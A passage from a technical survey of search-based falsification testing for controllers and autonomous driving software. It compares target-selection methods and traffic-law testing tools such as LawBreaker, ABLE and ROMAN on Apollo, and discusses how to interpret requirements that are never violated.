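| 0 (always greedy) | 59.8% | 58.7% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 85.8% | 59 |
| 0.8 | 90.0% | 88.5% | 59 |
| 0.9 | 93.3% | 89.4% | 61 |
| 1.0 (always random) | 83.3% | 80.6% | 55 |

Always choosing greedily is worse than choosing at random. On the self-driving car, the greedy search found violations of only one of the four limits, while the random search found violations of all four.

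The advantage of setting epsilon to 0.9 over purely random choice is much less certain. It comes from six parts, four of them in the eight-car platoon. A fifth is a lane-keeping limit, and because lane keeping has only two limits, it accounts for 6.3 of the 8.8 percentage points between the recalculated averages. Yet in the main experiment, where epsilon was also 0.9, two of the ten repetitions missed a lane-keeping limit too.

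The main experiment's average coverage was 83.9 percent, which is closer to the random search's 80.6 percent than to the 89.4 percent in the table. Shi and colleagues also tuned epsilon on their evaluation systems, and they warn that its best value may differ for other systems. Their ablation showed that aiming at single parts raised coverage a great deal, but there is little evidence that the greedy step contributed to this.

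The greedy step may help so little because it keeps choosing parts that earlier runs have already violated. It picks the part with the lowest past robustness, and a violated part has negative robustness. For example, if the car has exceeded a heading limit by 5 degrees and has never come closer than 0.1 metres to a distance limit, the greedy step chooses the heading limit again. Only the random step could choose the distance limit. Restricting the greedy step to parts that no run has violated would fix this, but the margins would still need scaling to make degrees and metres comparable.

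### Treating the parts as slot machines

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between trying out the machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to specifications with two parts. Each play is one step of a search aimed at one part, and the payout is what they call the hill-climbing gain:

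gain = (largest margin so far − latest margin) / largest margin so far

Only the steps aimed at a part count towards its gain. If those steps have lowered the engine's margin from 800 rpm to 320 rpm, the gain is 0.6. The gain would be the same in revolutions per hour, so the choice of units doesn't affect which part the search picks.

Zhang and colleagues tested an epsilon-greedy rule and a rule called UCB1, which picks the part with the highest value of:

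gain + c × √(2 ln k / n)

Here k is the number of steps so far, n is the number of steps aimed at this part, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for parts that the search has tried less often. Suppose that after 20 steps, the engine has a gain of 0.6 from 15 steps and the road speed a gain of 0.25 from five steps. With c set to 1, the engine scores 1.23 and the road speed 1.34, so the search tries the road speed next, although it has made less progress there.

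At each step, the optimiser keeps about ten candidate inputs and moves each one three times before it picks the best, so a step probably takes about 30 simulations. A budget of 1,500 simulations would then allow only 50 steps. That may be plenty for two parts, but it is fewer than two steps for each of the eight-car platoon's 30 parts.

Peltomäki and Porres use a simpler bandit. After each run, the part with the lowest margin gets a point, and the search picks its next target with probability proportional to each part's points. A part with 45 of 50 points has a 90 percent chance of being picked next. In a warm-up period beforehand, the search considers all the parts so that the first point totals are reasonably informative.

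The rule also saves training time. Each part has its own pair of neural networks, and the bandit trains only the chosen part's pair at each step. On the artificial problem with three functions, the bandit found the violation in 46 of 50 attempts, compared with 39 when every pair was trained at every step. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the problem suits the method because only one of the three parts can be violated.

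Both methods stop at the first violation, so the experiments with them didn't measure coverage. If the methods continued unchanged, they would tend to return to the part they had just violated. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a speed margin that falls from 20 to -5 has a gain of 1.25, while a part that is still satisfied cannot have a gain above 1. Under the points system, a violated part with a large negative margin would keep receiving points.

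Either method would suit coverage if it removed each part from the set of choices once a run violated it. The search would then favour the remaining parts that are easiest to violate, which is a sensible order.

*Unified Search for Multi Requirement Falsification for Cyber Physical Systems* also uses neural networks to generate tests, but it searches on the joint formula, which removes the need to choose between requirements. It reports a high falsification rate on all the benchmarks of the 2024 competition, with few runs needed to find violating inputs. This is good evidence that the search is efficient, but it isn't evidence of coverage if the rate is an ordinary success rate.

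### Aiming at one part while scoring them all

The focused search in *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification*, which checks every run against all the remaining requirements, has coverage as its goal. On the standard transmission car, it divides a budget of 3,000 runs as follows:

1. Spend up to 150 runs on corners, which are inputs with every setting at its minimum or maximum. Stop early if new violations stop appearing.
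2. Spend 990 runs measuring how strongly each setting affects each requirement.
3. Aim at the requirement with the lowest scaled margin, skipping recent targets.
4. Search over the settings that affect this requirement, and vary the other settings at random.
5. Remove every requirement that these runs violated, and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Step 2 starts from a random input and changes one setting at a time. It measures a setting's effect as the change in a requirement's robustness divided by the change in the setting. The car has ten throttle and brake settings, so each pass takes 11 runs. The method makes 90 passes and averages the results. These passes use a third of the budget, but an earlier version without this step performed worse.

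The list of recent targets in step 3 prevents the search from getting stuck on a requirement that no run can violate. This matters because only 51 of the 243 targeted searches found a violation of their target. Each campaign had about six targets, so the search used roughly 300 runs per target on average.

The simpler comparison method tried up to the same number of corners and spent the rest of the budget on random inputs. The table shows how many safety requirements each method violated, averaged over ten campaigns. The harder model adds 11 artificial input signals. Trying corners alone doesn't violate its additional requirements, because some of these signals have to stay in the middle of their range for a while.

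| Model and requirements | Number of requirements | Corners and random | Focused search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, easier limits | 16 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| Standard model, harder limits | 16 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Extra signals, easier limits | 32 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Extra signals, harder limits | 32 | 18.3 | 19.3 |

The focused search never violated more than one additional requirement on average. It was also slower. With extra signals and harder limits, it took an average of 733 runs to violate a requirement, counting only those it did violate, compared with 378 for the simple method of trying corners and random inputs. The article calls the simple method surprisingly efficient.

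Corners work well on this car because many of its limits are easiest to break with extreme inputs, such as full throttle and no braking. The order also helps, because the method first sets every signal to its minimum, then every signal to its maximum, and next tries corners in which each signal stays at one extreme throughout. Only four of the standard model's 1,024 corners are of this constant kind, one for each combination of high or low throttle and brake. The model with extra signals has almost nine trillion corners in total.

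All these results come from one plant, which the researchers chose because no other public benchmark had enough requirements. Its controller is not a neural network. A network may fail on ordinary inputs in the middle of the range, and tests at the corners would miss those failures, so the simple method could do worse on learned controllers.

### Changing the target during a run

MORLOT, a tool by Ul Haq and colleagues, can change its target at every time step. It tests a driving system by changing the traffic and weather around the car during the simulation. It learns which changes to make through Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each situation.

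MORLOT has one table for each requirement. At each time step, it does the following:

1. Record the situation, including the movements of the tested car, the vehicle in front and a pedestrian, as well as the weather and light.
2. Among the requirements that no run has violated, find the one that had the highest reward at the previous step. A high reward means that a violation is close.
3. Choose the best action in that requirement's table, or occasionally a random action. An action might slow the vehicle in front slightly or thicken the fog.
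4. Apply the action and update the tables of all the requirements.
5. If the car violates a requirement, save the sequence of actions and take that requirement off the list of targets.

This kind of method is called many-objective search, because it treats each requirement as a separate goal instead of combining them into one number.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested MORLOT on Transfuser, a neural-network driving system, in the CARLA simulator. At the time, Transfuser ranked highest among the publicly available systems on CARLA's leaderboard. Transfuser had to meet six requirements: stay in the lane, don't hit vehicles, don't hit pedestrians, don't hit fixed objects such as signs, reach the destination in time, and obey traffic lights.

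The evaluation compared MORLOT with random search and two established many-objective methods, MOSA and FITEST. Each method ran ten four-hour campaigns on each of three roads. The table gives the average number of requirements violated per campaign, calculated here from the reported counts for each requirement.

| Road | MORLOT | Random search | FITEST | MOSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
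| Left turn | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Right turn | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

MORLOT's coverage was between 40 and 52 percent, compared with 15 to 28 percent for random search. Only MORLOT made the car hit another vehicle (in 22 of 30 campaigns) or violate a traffic light (in eight). In one collision, the vehicle in front stopped abruptly and slowly moved out of the camera's view.

MORLOT's lead probably doesn't come from dropping violated requirements, because MOSA and FITEST also concentrate on the requirements that remain, and they did no better than random search. MORLOT could learn from every step of a run, whereas MOSA and FITEST had to fix the whole sequence of changes before a run started and found out how well it worked only when the run ended. A simulation took about five minutes, so four hours allowed roughly 48 runs. MOSA started with a population of six tests, so it had time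 for only about eight generations, with up to 2,500 steps in each test.

Random search did better than MORLOT on one requirement. On the straight road and the left turn, it made the car miss its time limit in 14 of 20 campaigns, while MORLOT did so in six. The published reward may explain this, because it rises as the car gets closer to its destination, which would encourage MORLOT to help the car arrive. The published reward for leaving the lane has the same problem, since it rises as the car gets closer to the centre. But MORLOT beat random search on that requirement, so the code may differ from the published formula.

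This is one study of one driving system in one simulator. *Parametric Falsification of Many Probabilistic Requirements Under Flakiness* (Camilli, 2025) provides further evidence for many-objective search. On four systems with different numbers of requirements, its method found more violations, and more severe ones, than random search and two established methods.

### Small and large budgets

When the budget allows fewer search attempts than there are parts, corners followed by random inputs are a good start. Every run counts towards every part, and the tester doesn't have to choose a target. The focused search's sensitivity analysis would take too many runs here, since 48 runs of the transmission car would cover only four passes.

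MORLOT is better suited to a slow simulator in which traffic or weather can change during a run, since its results came from about 48 runs per campaign. But the user has to define the situations, actions and rewards for each new system, and a misleading reward can make the search worse than random. With a simple controller whose only input is a starting state, MORLOT has nothing to change during the run.

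If the budget allows a few attempts per part, taking turns among the unviolated parts is hard to improve on. It guarantees each part an attempt, whereas an epsilon-greedy search does not. With 30 parts and epsilon at 0.9, the search needs about 150 attempts in total to have a 99 percent chance of targeting a part that the greedy step never picks. With epsilon at 0.1, it needs almost 1,400. If the network takes up most of the running time, a faster stand-in like Synthify's allows more attempts in the same time.

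Choosing parts at random works almost as well as taking turns once there are many attempts per part, and is convenient when many computers run attempts in parallel without sharing results. Equal shares become more wasteful as the budget grows, because parts that no run can violate keep using their full share. Capping the runs aimed at each part in one round, as the focused search does with its list of recent targets, limits this waste.

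A large budget also makes it worthwhile to learn about the system. Sensitivity analysis is most useful when there are many inputs and each requirement depends on only a few of them. A bandit that drops parts once they have been violated is promising when the search makes progress on some parts much faster than on others, but it needs enough steps to try every part several times before its estimates are useful. If the tester needs only one violation, the bandit can keep targeting the part that is easiest to violate, whatever the budget.

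## Testing driving software against traffic laws

MORLOT removed each of its six requirements from the list once the car had violated it. LawBreaker does the same with 82 violation patterns, which Sun and colleagues derived from 24 Chinese traffic rules. They used it to test Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator.

Apollo divides driving among several modules rather than using a single neural network. According to *VioHawk* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024), one module recognises obstacles and traffic signals, another predicts how the obstacles will move, a third plans a path, and a fourth turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Sun and colleagues tested Apollo 5.0, which they describe as controlled entirely by an ordinary program, and Apollo 6.0, which they describe as using deep learning in its decisions. The recognition module was unfinished in both,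 so on Baidu's recommendation they gave Apollo the true positions of obstacles from the simulator. A failure to notice a pedestrian therefore couldn't have caused any of the violations they found, although it could cause one in a real car.

### Two ways to get a yellow light wrong

A car can break the yellow-light rule, part of Article 38 of the Chinese regulations, by hesitating at the stop line or by rushing through when it had room to stop. Apollo did both, and in one run it caused an accident by rushing through.

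These two violations need opposite fixes. Engineers must fix the hesitation by making the car commit to crossing once it is at the line, and the rushing by making it brake sooner. Making the car more reluctant to enter a junction on yellow would reduce the rushing but worsen the hesitation. A team that recorded only "Article 38 violated" might make this change, see as many violations as before, and conclude that it had achieved nothing. A team that checked only for collisions might never notice the hesitation.

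Even knowing which pattern a run matches isn't always enough to choose a repair. The formula for rushing covers any car within 3.5 units of distance before the line, whatever its speed. If the unit is a metre, a car travelling at 30 km/h would have to brake at about 10 m/s² to stop in that distance, roughly the limit of tyres on a dry road. Some runs that match the pattern may therefore show a car that couldn't have stopped, and in those cases the formula needs repair.

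### Breeding tests for the remaining patterns

A test in LawBreaker is a traffic scene that specifies where Apollo's car starts, where the other vehicles and pedestrians go and how fast, what obstacles are on the road, the time of day and the weather. Apollo then drives the car through the scene.

LawBreaker computes the robustness of each violation pattern, not of the law itself, so the signs are the reverse of the usual ones. For a law that limits speed to 80 km/h, the pattern is "at some moment, the speed is above 80". A run that peaks at 70 scores -10, and one that reaches 85 scores 5. A score of zero or more counts as a match. The search works as follows:

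1. Generate 20 random tests and run them.
2. Score every run against all the patterns that no run has matched yet.
3. When a run matches a pattern, save the test and remove the pattern from the list.
4. For each remaining pattern, keep the test that has come closest to matching it.
5. Rank the kept tests by score. Pick one from the top half and another from the whole ranking, and make the higher-scoring one a parent. Repeat until there are enough parents.
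6. Create 20 new tests by exchanging settings between parents and changing some settings at random. Run them and go back to step 2.

Parents can exchange settings such as vehicle types, but not the positions of vehicles and pedestrians, because that could produce impossible scenes.

Step 4 protects the search against masking. It keeps the test that has come closest to running a red light even if other tests have come much closer to speeding. Step 5 partly undoes this protection, because it ranks scores for different patterns against each other. A test that is 1 km/h short of one pattern outranks a test that is 3 metres short of another. Patterns that no test can match also stay on the list, so the search keeps using their closest tests as parents.

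### Three patterns better than random

Sun and colleagues ran LawBreaker in three scenarios: a T-junction with traffic lights, a road where the car had to overtake slow and stationary vehicles, and a junction of two-way roads with traffic lights. Each campaign consisted of the 20 initial tests and 20 generations of 20, or 420 tests. For each combination of scenario and Apollo version, they ran four of these campaigns and four campaigns of 420 purely random tests. The table gives the average number of patterns matched per campaign, out of 82, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

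| Scenario | Apollo version | LawBreaker | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 6.0 | 25.0 (21–27) | 21.25 (15–26) |
| Overtaking | 6.0 | 25.0 (23–27) | 20.25 (15–22) |
| Two-way junction | 6.0 | 23.5 (22–25) | 18.75 (15–23) |
| T-junction | 5.0 | 23.5 (22–27) | 21.25 (21–22) |
| Overtaking | 5.0 | 16.25 (15–17) | 14.75 (14–15) |
| Two-way junction | 5.0 | 24.5 (24–25) | 23.75 (23–25) |

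No campaign matched more than 27 patterns (33 percent coverage), and the best random campaign matched 26. Random testing found most of what LawBreaker found, averaging 20 patterns over all six rows to LawBreaker's 23. The gap was widest on Apollo 6.0, where four random campaigns that each matched exactly 15 patterns account for more than half of it. LawBreaker's average is higher in every row, so its advantage is probably real, and its search adds little to the running time, most of which is simulation.

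One reason may be that there were too few tests. At least 55 patterns remained unmatched in every campaign, so the 400 bred tests came to at most about seven per unmatched pattern. Li and colleagues, who later ran LawBreaker on Apollo 7.0, suggest two more reasons. For traffic-light rules, LawBreaker's score depends mainly on the car's speed and its distance from the stop line, which are poor measures of how close the car is to running a red light while the light is still green. They also found that LawBreaker often produced scenes close to a violation, but its random changes rarely turned them into violations.

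### Fourteen laws and 173 accidents

Across all the campaigns, Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules, 12 of them with version 5.0 and all 14 with version 6.0. Sun and colleagues call these rules laws, but many are clauses of longer articles. Counted by article, Apollo broke 8 of 13. The 27 patterns come from a single campaign. All the campaigns together may have matched many more, since the car can break different rules when overtaking than at a T-junction, but the paper doesn't give a pooled count.

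The violations vary widely in seriousness. Apollo misjudged its distance from a large turning vehicle while overtaking and hit it. It drove fast through heavy rain and fog, stood still at a green light, and in one scenario drove in circles instead of changing lanes to reach its destination. Four of the 14 rules concern signalling. Sun and colleagues reran each problematic scenario at least three times to check that the problem recurred.

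In 173 tests, the car broke a law and had an accident. The published table marks a rule as linked to accidents if at least one run violated the rule and ended in an accident, so a mark beside a signalling rule doesn't mean the missing signal caused a crash.

Apollo 5.0 had 77 of these accidents and Apollo 6.0 had 96. Sun and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to deep learning making version 6.0 drive more aggressively, but the accident counts are weak evidence for this. Each version went through 5,040 LawBreaker tests, so the accident rates are 1.5 and 1.9 percent, and chance could explain a difference of that size. Version 6.0 matched far more patterns than version 5.0 only in the overtaking scenario, and it matched slightly fewer at the two-way junction.

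Other researchers have had trouble recreating such violations. LawBreaker's developers and another team had published videos and reports of violations of 27 laws. Li and colleagues tried to recreate them on Apollo 7.0 from this material, but succeeded for only ten of the laws. For three others, Baidu had repaired the faulty code, and for the remaining 14, the material didn't describe the scene precisely enough. A team that wants others to check its coverage should therefore publish its test files as well as the list of broken laws.

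### ABLE: sampling in proportion to reward

In 2023, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues presented a successor called ABLE in *Testing automated driving systems by breaking many laws efficiently*. ABLE replaces breeding with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a neural network that builds a scene step by step and learns to produce each scene with a probability proportional to its reward. If one scene has a reward of 3 and another a reward of 1, the network should generate the first three times as often but still generate the second, which a search for only the highest reward would tend to abandon.

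The reward depends on how close a scene comes to breaking a law. ABLE updates the reward during testing to favour violations that no test has produced yet and kinds of scene that ABLE has rarely tried. This again directs the search towards other violations after each new one, but by changing the reward instead of choosing different parents.

ABLE's list has 81 "violation situations" from 13 articles of Chinese law and 43 from 16 articles of Singaporean law. The Chinese list is almost the same size as LawBreaker's, which has 82 patterns. ABLE found violations of 17 percent more laws than the best earlier method on Apollo 6.0 and 25 percent more on Apollo 7.0, and most of the additional laws were hard to break. These percentages compare two tools and don't measure coverage, so a 25 percent increase could mean ten laws instead of eight, or 20 instead of 16.

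### ROMAN: weighting by severity and frequency

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ROMAN*, add a judgement of how much each violation matters. A large language model reads official penalty rules and driver-training material, then scores each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and from 0 to 4 for how often it occurs in real driving. The weight is:

weight = severity × occurrence / 4

A panel of one senior traffic police officer, two developers and two test engineers reviewed the weights. Four language models also ranked the violations in similar orders, with correlations above 0.9.

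Because the two scores are multiplied, a catastrophic but rare violation (severity 4, occurrence 1) gets the same weight, 1, as a trivial but very common one (severity 1, occurrence 4). The occurrence score lowers the weight of anything rare, although Chi and colleagues say that their weighting prioritises rare but critical scenarios. This weighting is reasonable for estimating total harm, but a tester looking for rare disasters might prefer to weight by severity alone.

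ROMAN multiplies each violation's margin by its weight and uses the largest result as the scene's reward. A scene that breaks ten rules therefore gets the same reward as one that breaks only the highest-scoring of those rules by the same margin. Unless the margins are rescaled, their units also affect which violation scores highest.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, generates the scenes. It can represent how several vehicles' movements combine. It was trained on 12,800 scenes from LawBreaker and, as in ABLE, learns to generate scenes in proportion to their reward. A second network estimates the reward with an average error of 7 percent and takes about a hundredth of a second, compared with 87 seconds for a simulation. Chi and colleagues report training times of 2.3 to 4.1 hours, but simulating the 12,800 scenes at 87 seconds each would take about 310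 hours.

Apollo 8.0 was tested in the CARLA simulator against 81 formulas, using 1,024 scenes on each of the first two road types in the table and 512 on each of the others. The three middle columns show the average number of formulas the car violated per scene.

| Road type | ROMAN | ABLE | LawBreaker | Clauses missed by ABLE | Clauses missed by LawBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 9.86 | 9.12 | 4.90 | 1 | 5 |
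| Junction of one-way roads | 8.07 | 7.23 | 3.44 | 3 | 9 |
| Junction of two-way roads | 6.41 | 5.94 | 4.11 | 3 | 8 |
| Junction of a one-way and a two-way road | 7.15 | 7.07 | 6.78 | 0 | 4 |

ROMAN missed no clauses. According to the paper's abstract, it found 7.91 percent more violations per scene than ABLE and 55.96 percent more than LawBreaker, but these figures are only for junctions of two-way roads. Across the four road types, it found 1 to 12 percent more than ABLE and 5 to 135 percent more than LawBreaker.

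The number of violations per scene doesn't measure coverage, because a tool could score ten on every scene by causing violations of the same ten formulas each time. One mistake can also count several times because formulas overlap. For example, when Apollo hesitated at a yellow light, it also broke the red-light rule. The weights guide the search but don't affect the score. Chi and colleagues report a "high-risk violation rate" of 18.25 percent for ROMAN and 15.5 percent for ABLE. They define this rate as the share of scenes with more than ten violations of any severity, so a scene with 11 minor violations counts as high-risk but a scene in which the car runs one red light does not.

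The clauses each tool missed are better evidence of breadth, and by that measure ROMAN is clearly ahead of LawBreaker and slightly ahead of ABLE. With the weights switched off, ROMAN covered fewer of the heavily weighted clauses, so the weighting seems to work as intended. But it is surprising that ROMAN got Apollo to break every clause, since Apollo 6.0 never broke 10 of LawBreaker's 24 rules. ROMAN may search better, and the newer Apollo, the different simulator and the software that connects them may also have made some violations easier to produce.

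### Comparing the figures

Two other studies ran LawBreaker and ABLE on Apollo 7.0. Li and colleagues developed VioHawk, which marks the areas of the map where the car would be breaking a law at a given moment, such as the area just past the stop line while the light is red. It then adds or moves other vehicles to block the legal ways forward. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SLaFE, which uses a language model to turn the text of a law into a starting scene and shares promising scenes between similar laws. Without this sharing, SLaFE produced violations of nine of the ten laws instead of all ten.

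| Study | What it counted | LawBreaker | ABLE | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Patterns matched in one campaign | At most 27 of 82 | Not tested | Not applicable |
| Li and colleagues | Known violations reproduced | 9 of 42 | 13 of 42 | 40 of 42 (VioHawk) |
| Liu and colleagues | Laws broken | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 (SLaFE) |
| Chi and colleagues | Clauses missed per road type | 4 to 9 | 0 to 3 | 0 (ROMAN) |

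LawBreaker's score is 33 percent at best in the first row, 21 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. These percentages can't be compared, because the studies used different versions of Apollo, different budgets and, above all, different lists of violations. Seven of the ten laws behind the second and third rows are American, while LawBreaker's developers had tested it on Chinese law. None of the ten concerns signalling, but four of the 14 rules that Apollo broke in LawBreaker's original tests do.

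Even tests of the same law can give different results. Li and colleagues, who developed VioHawk, used it to test Apollo 7.0 against the law that prohibits driving over a crosswalk while another vehicle is waiting behind it. VioHawk found a violation on all five road layouts they tried, each time in under 12 minutes. Liu and colleagues gave VioHawk three hours on the same law, with the same version of Apollo and the same simulator, and it never found a violation. The starting scenes probably explain the difference, since Li and colleagues prepared their own and Liu and colleagues used scenes that SLaFE had generated.

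Rankings within a study are more reliable, and in all three comparisons ABLE beats LawBreaker and the new tool beats both. But the developers of the new tool ran each comparison. Jun Sun of Singapore Management University co-wrote the LawBreaker, ABLE and ROMAN papers. This makes it less likely that the ROMAN team set up the older tools badly, but it also means that the results in these papers come from overlapping groups.

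The studies' results are most consistent about which violations a tool misses. Chi and colleagues found that ABLE produced no overtaking violations in ten hours. It also failed in all four of Li and colleagues' overtaking scenarios and on the overtaking law in the study by Liu and colleagues. Overtaking violations often require another vehicle to be in the right place, and ABLE rarely puts one there. Testers using ABLE should therefore build some overtaking scenes by hand.

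## What it means when a part is never violated

ABLE produced no overtaking violations, but other tools did, so ABLE's result reflects its tests rather than lawful driving by Apollo. Testers usually don't have other tools' results to compare, so when a part of the specification is never violated in thousands of runs, there are four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Example | What would support it |
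|---|---|---|
| The controller satisfies the part | The car always steers back in time | A proof |
| The tests never reached a situation in which it could fail | The road has no traffic lights, so the car can't run a red one | No run comes near the limit, or a rule's "if" clause is never true |
| The search was too weak | It settles on starting states with a small positive margin | Another search finds a violation |
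| The formula, threshold or logging is wrong | The limit is 90 degrees, but the log is in radians and never exceeds 3.14 | A run that obviously breaks the limit still passes |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a team that corrects its units may then find that its search is also too weak. Violation coverage can't distinguish between them, because each one produces the same empty column in the grid of runs and parts.

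### A pendulum that broke one limit in four

The experiments by Shi and colleagues include an unsolved case. A network of 720 neurons has to keep a pendulum upright for 200 time steps. The angle must stay within 90 degrees of vertical and the angular velocity within π/2 radians per second. Each limit applies in both directions, so the specification has four parts. Synthify found a violation in every attempt, but in each set of 50 attempts it found violations of only one of the four. Coverage was also 25 percent at all 11 settings of epsilon, from always greedy to always random.

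Shi and colleagues then tested a larger network, with 2,900 neurons, on the pendulum, and Synthify found violations of all four parts. So all four can physically be violated. PSY-TaLiRo found no violations by either network in 500 attempts on each. A tester using only PSY-TaLiRo would have had the same result for both networks, and for the larger one it would have been misleading on all four parts.

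The smaller network may satisfy the other three parts, but the published results also fit other explanations. Running Synthify at 11 settings of epsilon gives much weaker evidence than 11 different searches would, because epsilon changes only how Synthify chooses its target. At every setting, Synthify searches with a linear formula in place of the network, so all 11 searches can miss the same violations.

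Synthify also found violations slowly on this pendulum, about 24 in ten minutes, compared with 151 to 627 on the other seven systems. It may have spent most of its time on parts it couldn't violate, or the one part it did violate may be hard to violate.

The specification is slightly unclear because the formula joins the angle and velocity limits with "and", while the description in words joins them with "or". Under "or", a run would be unsafe only if it broke an angle limit and a velocity limit at the same moment, and the list of four parts would be wrong.

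Several things would help to settle the question:

- The name of the violated part in each repetition. If it varied, the pooled coverage is already above 25 percent.
- The lowest margin that the real network reached on each of the other parts.
- Searches that run the real network throughout, aimed at those parts.
- A grid of starting states. The pendulum has only two state variables, so 100 values of each would take 10,000 runs.
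- A proof that the network satisfies each remaining part, or a run that violates it.

### Checking for activation

The easiest check uses runs the team already has. *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* pairs safety requirements with activation requirements, which at least one run should satisfy. In its example, a car must never exceed 120 miles per hour, and the activation requirement is that it exceeds 100 at some point. If no run exceeds 100, the lack of violations is weak evidence that the controller obeys the limit.

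The article measures activation coverage as follows:

Cover(T, R) = |{a ∈ Rₐ : some trace in T satisfies a} ∪ {a ∈ act(φ) : some trace in T violates φ}| / |Rₐ|

T is the set of traces, R is the full set of requirements, and Rₐ is the set of activation requirements. For a safety requirement φ, act(φ) is the set of its activation requirements. Vertical bars denote the size of a set. An activation requirement therefore counts if some run satisfies it or if some run violates its safety requirement.

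In the earlier example of 50 runs, the car left its lane, followed too closely, came within 0.5 km/h of speeding, and never came closer than 3.1 m/s² to its braking limit. Suppose the speed part counts as activated when the car comes within 5 km/h of the speed limit, and the braking part when it comes within 2 m/s² of the braking limit. Then three of the four parts were activated and two were violated, so activation coverage is 75 percent and violation coverage is 50 percent. The team should look for situations that require hard braking before drawing any conclusion about the braking part.

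These thresholds are a matter of judgement. If the car only had to exceed 20 mph, almost every run would activate the 120 mph limit, and the measure would be useless.

On the standard transmission car with the easier limits, both methods in the article met all 19 activation requirements, but one left an average of 0.5 safety requirements unviolated and the other 1.1. Lack of activation, as the article defines it, can't explain why those requirements weren't violated. With extra signals and harder limits, about 11 of the 38 activation requirements remained unmet, so some parts of that specification were never seriously tested.

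For a traffic rule, the natural activation requirement is the "if" clause. Testing the rule that a car must stop if the light is red requires at least one run in which the car reaches the line on red. No search can produce such a run on a road without traffic lights, so the tester needs a different scene. Some of the patterns that LawBreaker failed to match may have been impossible in the scenario it used.

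The choice of inputs can also keep an "if" clause false. One rule for the transmission car limits its speed only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. Full throttle is the best way to break the 120 limit, but it almost certainly takes the engine past 3,000 rpm, and then this rule can't be violated.

The robustness of an if-then rule doesn't show whether the "if" clause ever came true, because it is the larger of two margins, how far the "if" clause is from true and how far the "then" clause is from false. A large value may mean only that the "if" clause was far from true. Testers should therefore log the "if" clause separately and count the runs in which it came true.

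A falsification tool can also search for activation directly. "The speed exceeds 100 at some moment" is the negation of "the speed never exceeds 100", so the tool can treat the second statement as one more requirement to violate. Both methods in the article do this.

### More budget, then a different search

If the runs activate a part without violating it, the next step is to search for longer. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of finding a violation, there is a 36 percent chance that 50 attempts will all fail, but only a 5 percent chance that 150 will. The lowest margin so far roughly indicates whether more searching is worthwhile. The search should continue if that margin is still falling, but if it has been flat for hundreds of runs, the same search is unlikely to get much further.

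A robustness margin that never changes is a different warning sign. In one campaign in *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification*, no input had a measurable effect on the robustness of one requirement. The article suggests this can happen when a requirement is essentially yes-or-no, so that its robustness changes only when a run violates it. The robustness would also stay constant if a logged signal were disconnected.

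A second search method often finds what the first one missed. The article compares its focused search with a simple method that tries corners and then random inputs. Each requirement in each campaign counts as one case, including activation requirements. The focused search succeeded in about a fifth of the cases that the simple method missed (93 of 473), and the simple method succeeded in about a seventh of those that the focused search missed (62 of 442).

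Giving the same tool a narrower target sometimes reveals a violation it missed before. When PSY-TaLiRo searched the self-driving car's whole specification, it never found a violation of either distance limit. Shi and colleagues also gave it only the rule that a car more than 2.0 metres from the centreline must return within 20 steps, and it found a violation in two thirds of its attempts. Every run that breaks this rule also breaks at least one of the original distance limits, so the car could violate at least one of them, and the earlier search was too weak to show it.

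The second method should choose its inputs differently from the first. Simulated annealing perturbs its inputs at random, whereas *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) presents a search that aims at a particular unsafe state. This search trains a neural network to estimate how the starting state must change to move the later state in a given direction. It then shifts the starting state in small steps, so that each run should pass closer to the target, and simulates the real system every few steps to correct its estimates.

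NExG can also help indicate whether a state is out of reach. In one test, Goyal and colleagues estimated the region that a system could reach and picked 200 random points in it. The search came within 0.004 of 137 of them. For most of the other 63, the best starting state it found lay on the boundary of the permitted range, which suggests that reaching the target would require a start outside that range. This evidence is not conclusive, because a weak search can also get stuck at a boundary.

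### Planting faults

Even several failed searches don't show that the tests could have detected a violation. A tester can find out by breaking the controller on purpose, starting with the crudest fault:

1. Edit a saved trace so that it clearly breaks the limit, and run the checking program on it. If the program reports no violation, the formula, threshold or units are wrong.
2. Put a gross fault in the controller, such as steering fixed hard to the right, and run the closed loop. If the car leaves the road but the grid stays empty, the error is probably in the logging.
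3. Plant subtler faults, such as a steering bias of one degree, a short delay, or an error that occurs only in a small range of states. Make them smaller until the search no longer finds the violation.

The tester must know that each faulty controller really violates the part, for example by running it from a hand-picked starting state. Otherwise, when the search finds no violation, the tester can't tell whether it missed one or there was none to find. The third step matters most for learned controllers because their faults may be confined to a narrow range of inputs, and a search that detects steering fixed to the right may still miss such faults.

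The larger pendulum network was an unplanned test of this kind. It can violate all four parts, and PSY-TaLiRo missed every one, so the tool's failure to find violations in the smaller network is very weak evidence that there are none. Synthify passed the same test, which makes its result on the smaller network more credible. But Synthify builds a new linear formula to stand in for each network, and the formula may be a good substitute for one network and a poor one for the other.

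### Proving that a part holds

Testing can't prove that a controller satisfies a part from every permitted starting state, because there are infinitely many of them. Formal verification sometimes can. The most common method for neural-network controllers is reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once:

1. Start with the set of all permitted starting states, such as every heading within 5 degrees and every distance within 10 centimetres of the centreline.
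2. Compute bounds that contain every action the network could choose for any state in the set.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could pass through before the next action.
4. If this set includes a state that breaks the part, stop with the result "undecided". Otherwise take the states possible at the next action and return to step 2, until the time window ends.

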